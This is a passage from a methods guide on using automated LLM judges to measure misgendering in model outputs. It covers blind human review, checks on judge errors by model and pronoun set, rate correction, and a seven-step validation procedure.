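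Reviewers checking a judge's misgendering labels should make their own decision before they read its explanation. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in conversations, annotators looked again at texts on which they had disagreed with the judge. This time they saw its label and reasoning, and they found many of its labels acceptable. The paper does not treat this as independent agreement, since the explanation may have influenced them. Mixing in some unflagged texts would also keep reviewers from assuming that every text contains misgendering.

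It is reasonable to rank models with an automated judge when the gaps between their misgendering rates are large and the judge makes similar mistakes about each model. The second condition needs checking because a judge may make mostly one kind of mistake on a particular model's texts. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, for example, most of the judge's errors on texts by one model, OPT, were harmless texts that it labelled hateful. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which concerns judges of search results, recommends comparing individual labels with human ones as well as comparing rankings. If two models have similar misgendering rates, people should label texts from both before anyone ranks one above the other.

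A reported rate needs a correction even if the judge has passed validation. The two GenRes judges had similar kappas on status but still disagreed about the direction of the gap for two models. If a judge cannot reduce the uncertainty of the human labels, the developer might as well report the human labels alone.

**Comparing groups** needs the most human involvement, because a judge that is more accurate on one group's pronouns can create or hide a difference between groups. The case for giving affected people a central role is also strongest here. If a model mostly avoids pronouns for people who use *xe*, whether the study finds a gap could depend on whether avoidance counts as misgendering. People who use neopronouns should help decide that.

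### A validation procedure

1. **Fix the definition.** Write the rules with people whom misgendering affects, and cover hard cases such as missing pronouns, quotations and *they* for someone who uses *he*. Do this before looking at any of the judge's labels. Then reverse one of the rules and check that the judge's labels change with it.

2. **Supply the gender profile.** Give the judge and the annotators the same profile, including accepted nouns and spelling variants of neopronouns. Include private or invented people in the test as well as celebrities, since a judge may remember facts about celebrities that conflict with the profile.

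3. **Label a sample with qualified annotators.** Draw texts at random from the output that the judge will label. Add a separate set of examples for rare pronoun sets. The annotators should pass a test that includes neopronouns and should not see the judge's labels. At least three people should label each text, and the developer should keep every individual label.

4. **Measure human–human agreement.** Do this before scoring the judge, and separately for each pronoun set. If annotators often disagree about one type of text, clarify the rule and have them label new examples. Record texts that remain open to dispute as unresolved.

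5. **Score the judge for each pronoun set.** Report its sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and use the alternative annotator test with weights for rare labels to compare it with individual people. Repeat the scoring on texts rewritten in other styles. If the judge fails for *xe*, have people label those texts instead.

6. **Correct the rate.** Use only the random sample for this, without the added examples. Publish the corrected rate and its interval beside the uncorrected one, together with the definition, the prompt and the judge's exact version.

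7. **Repeat the validation when something changes.** A new judge or prompt can label the old texts again, so the existing human labels are still useful. A new version of the model under test requires new texts and new human labels. A new domain, such as fiction instead of meeting summaries, may also require new rules and profiles.
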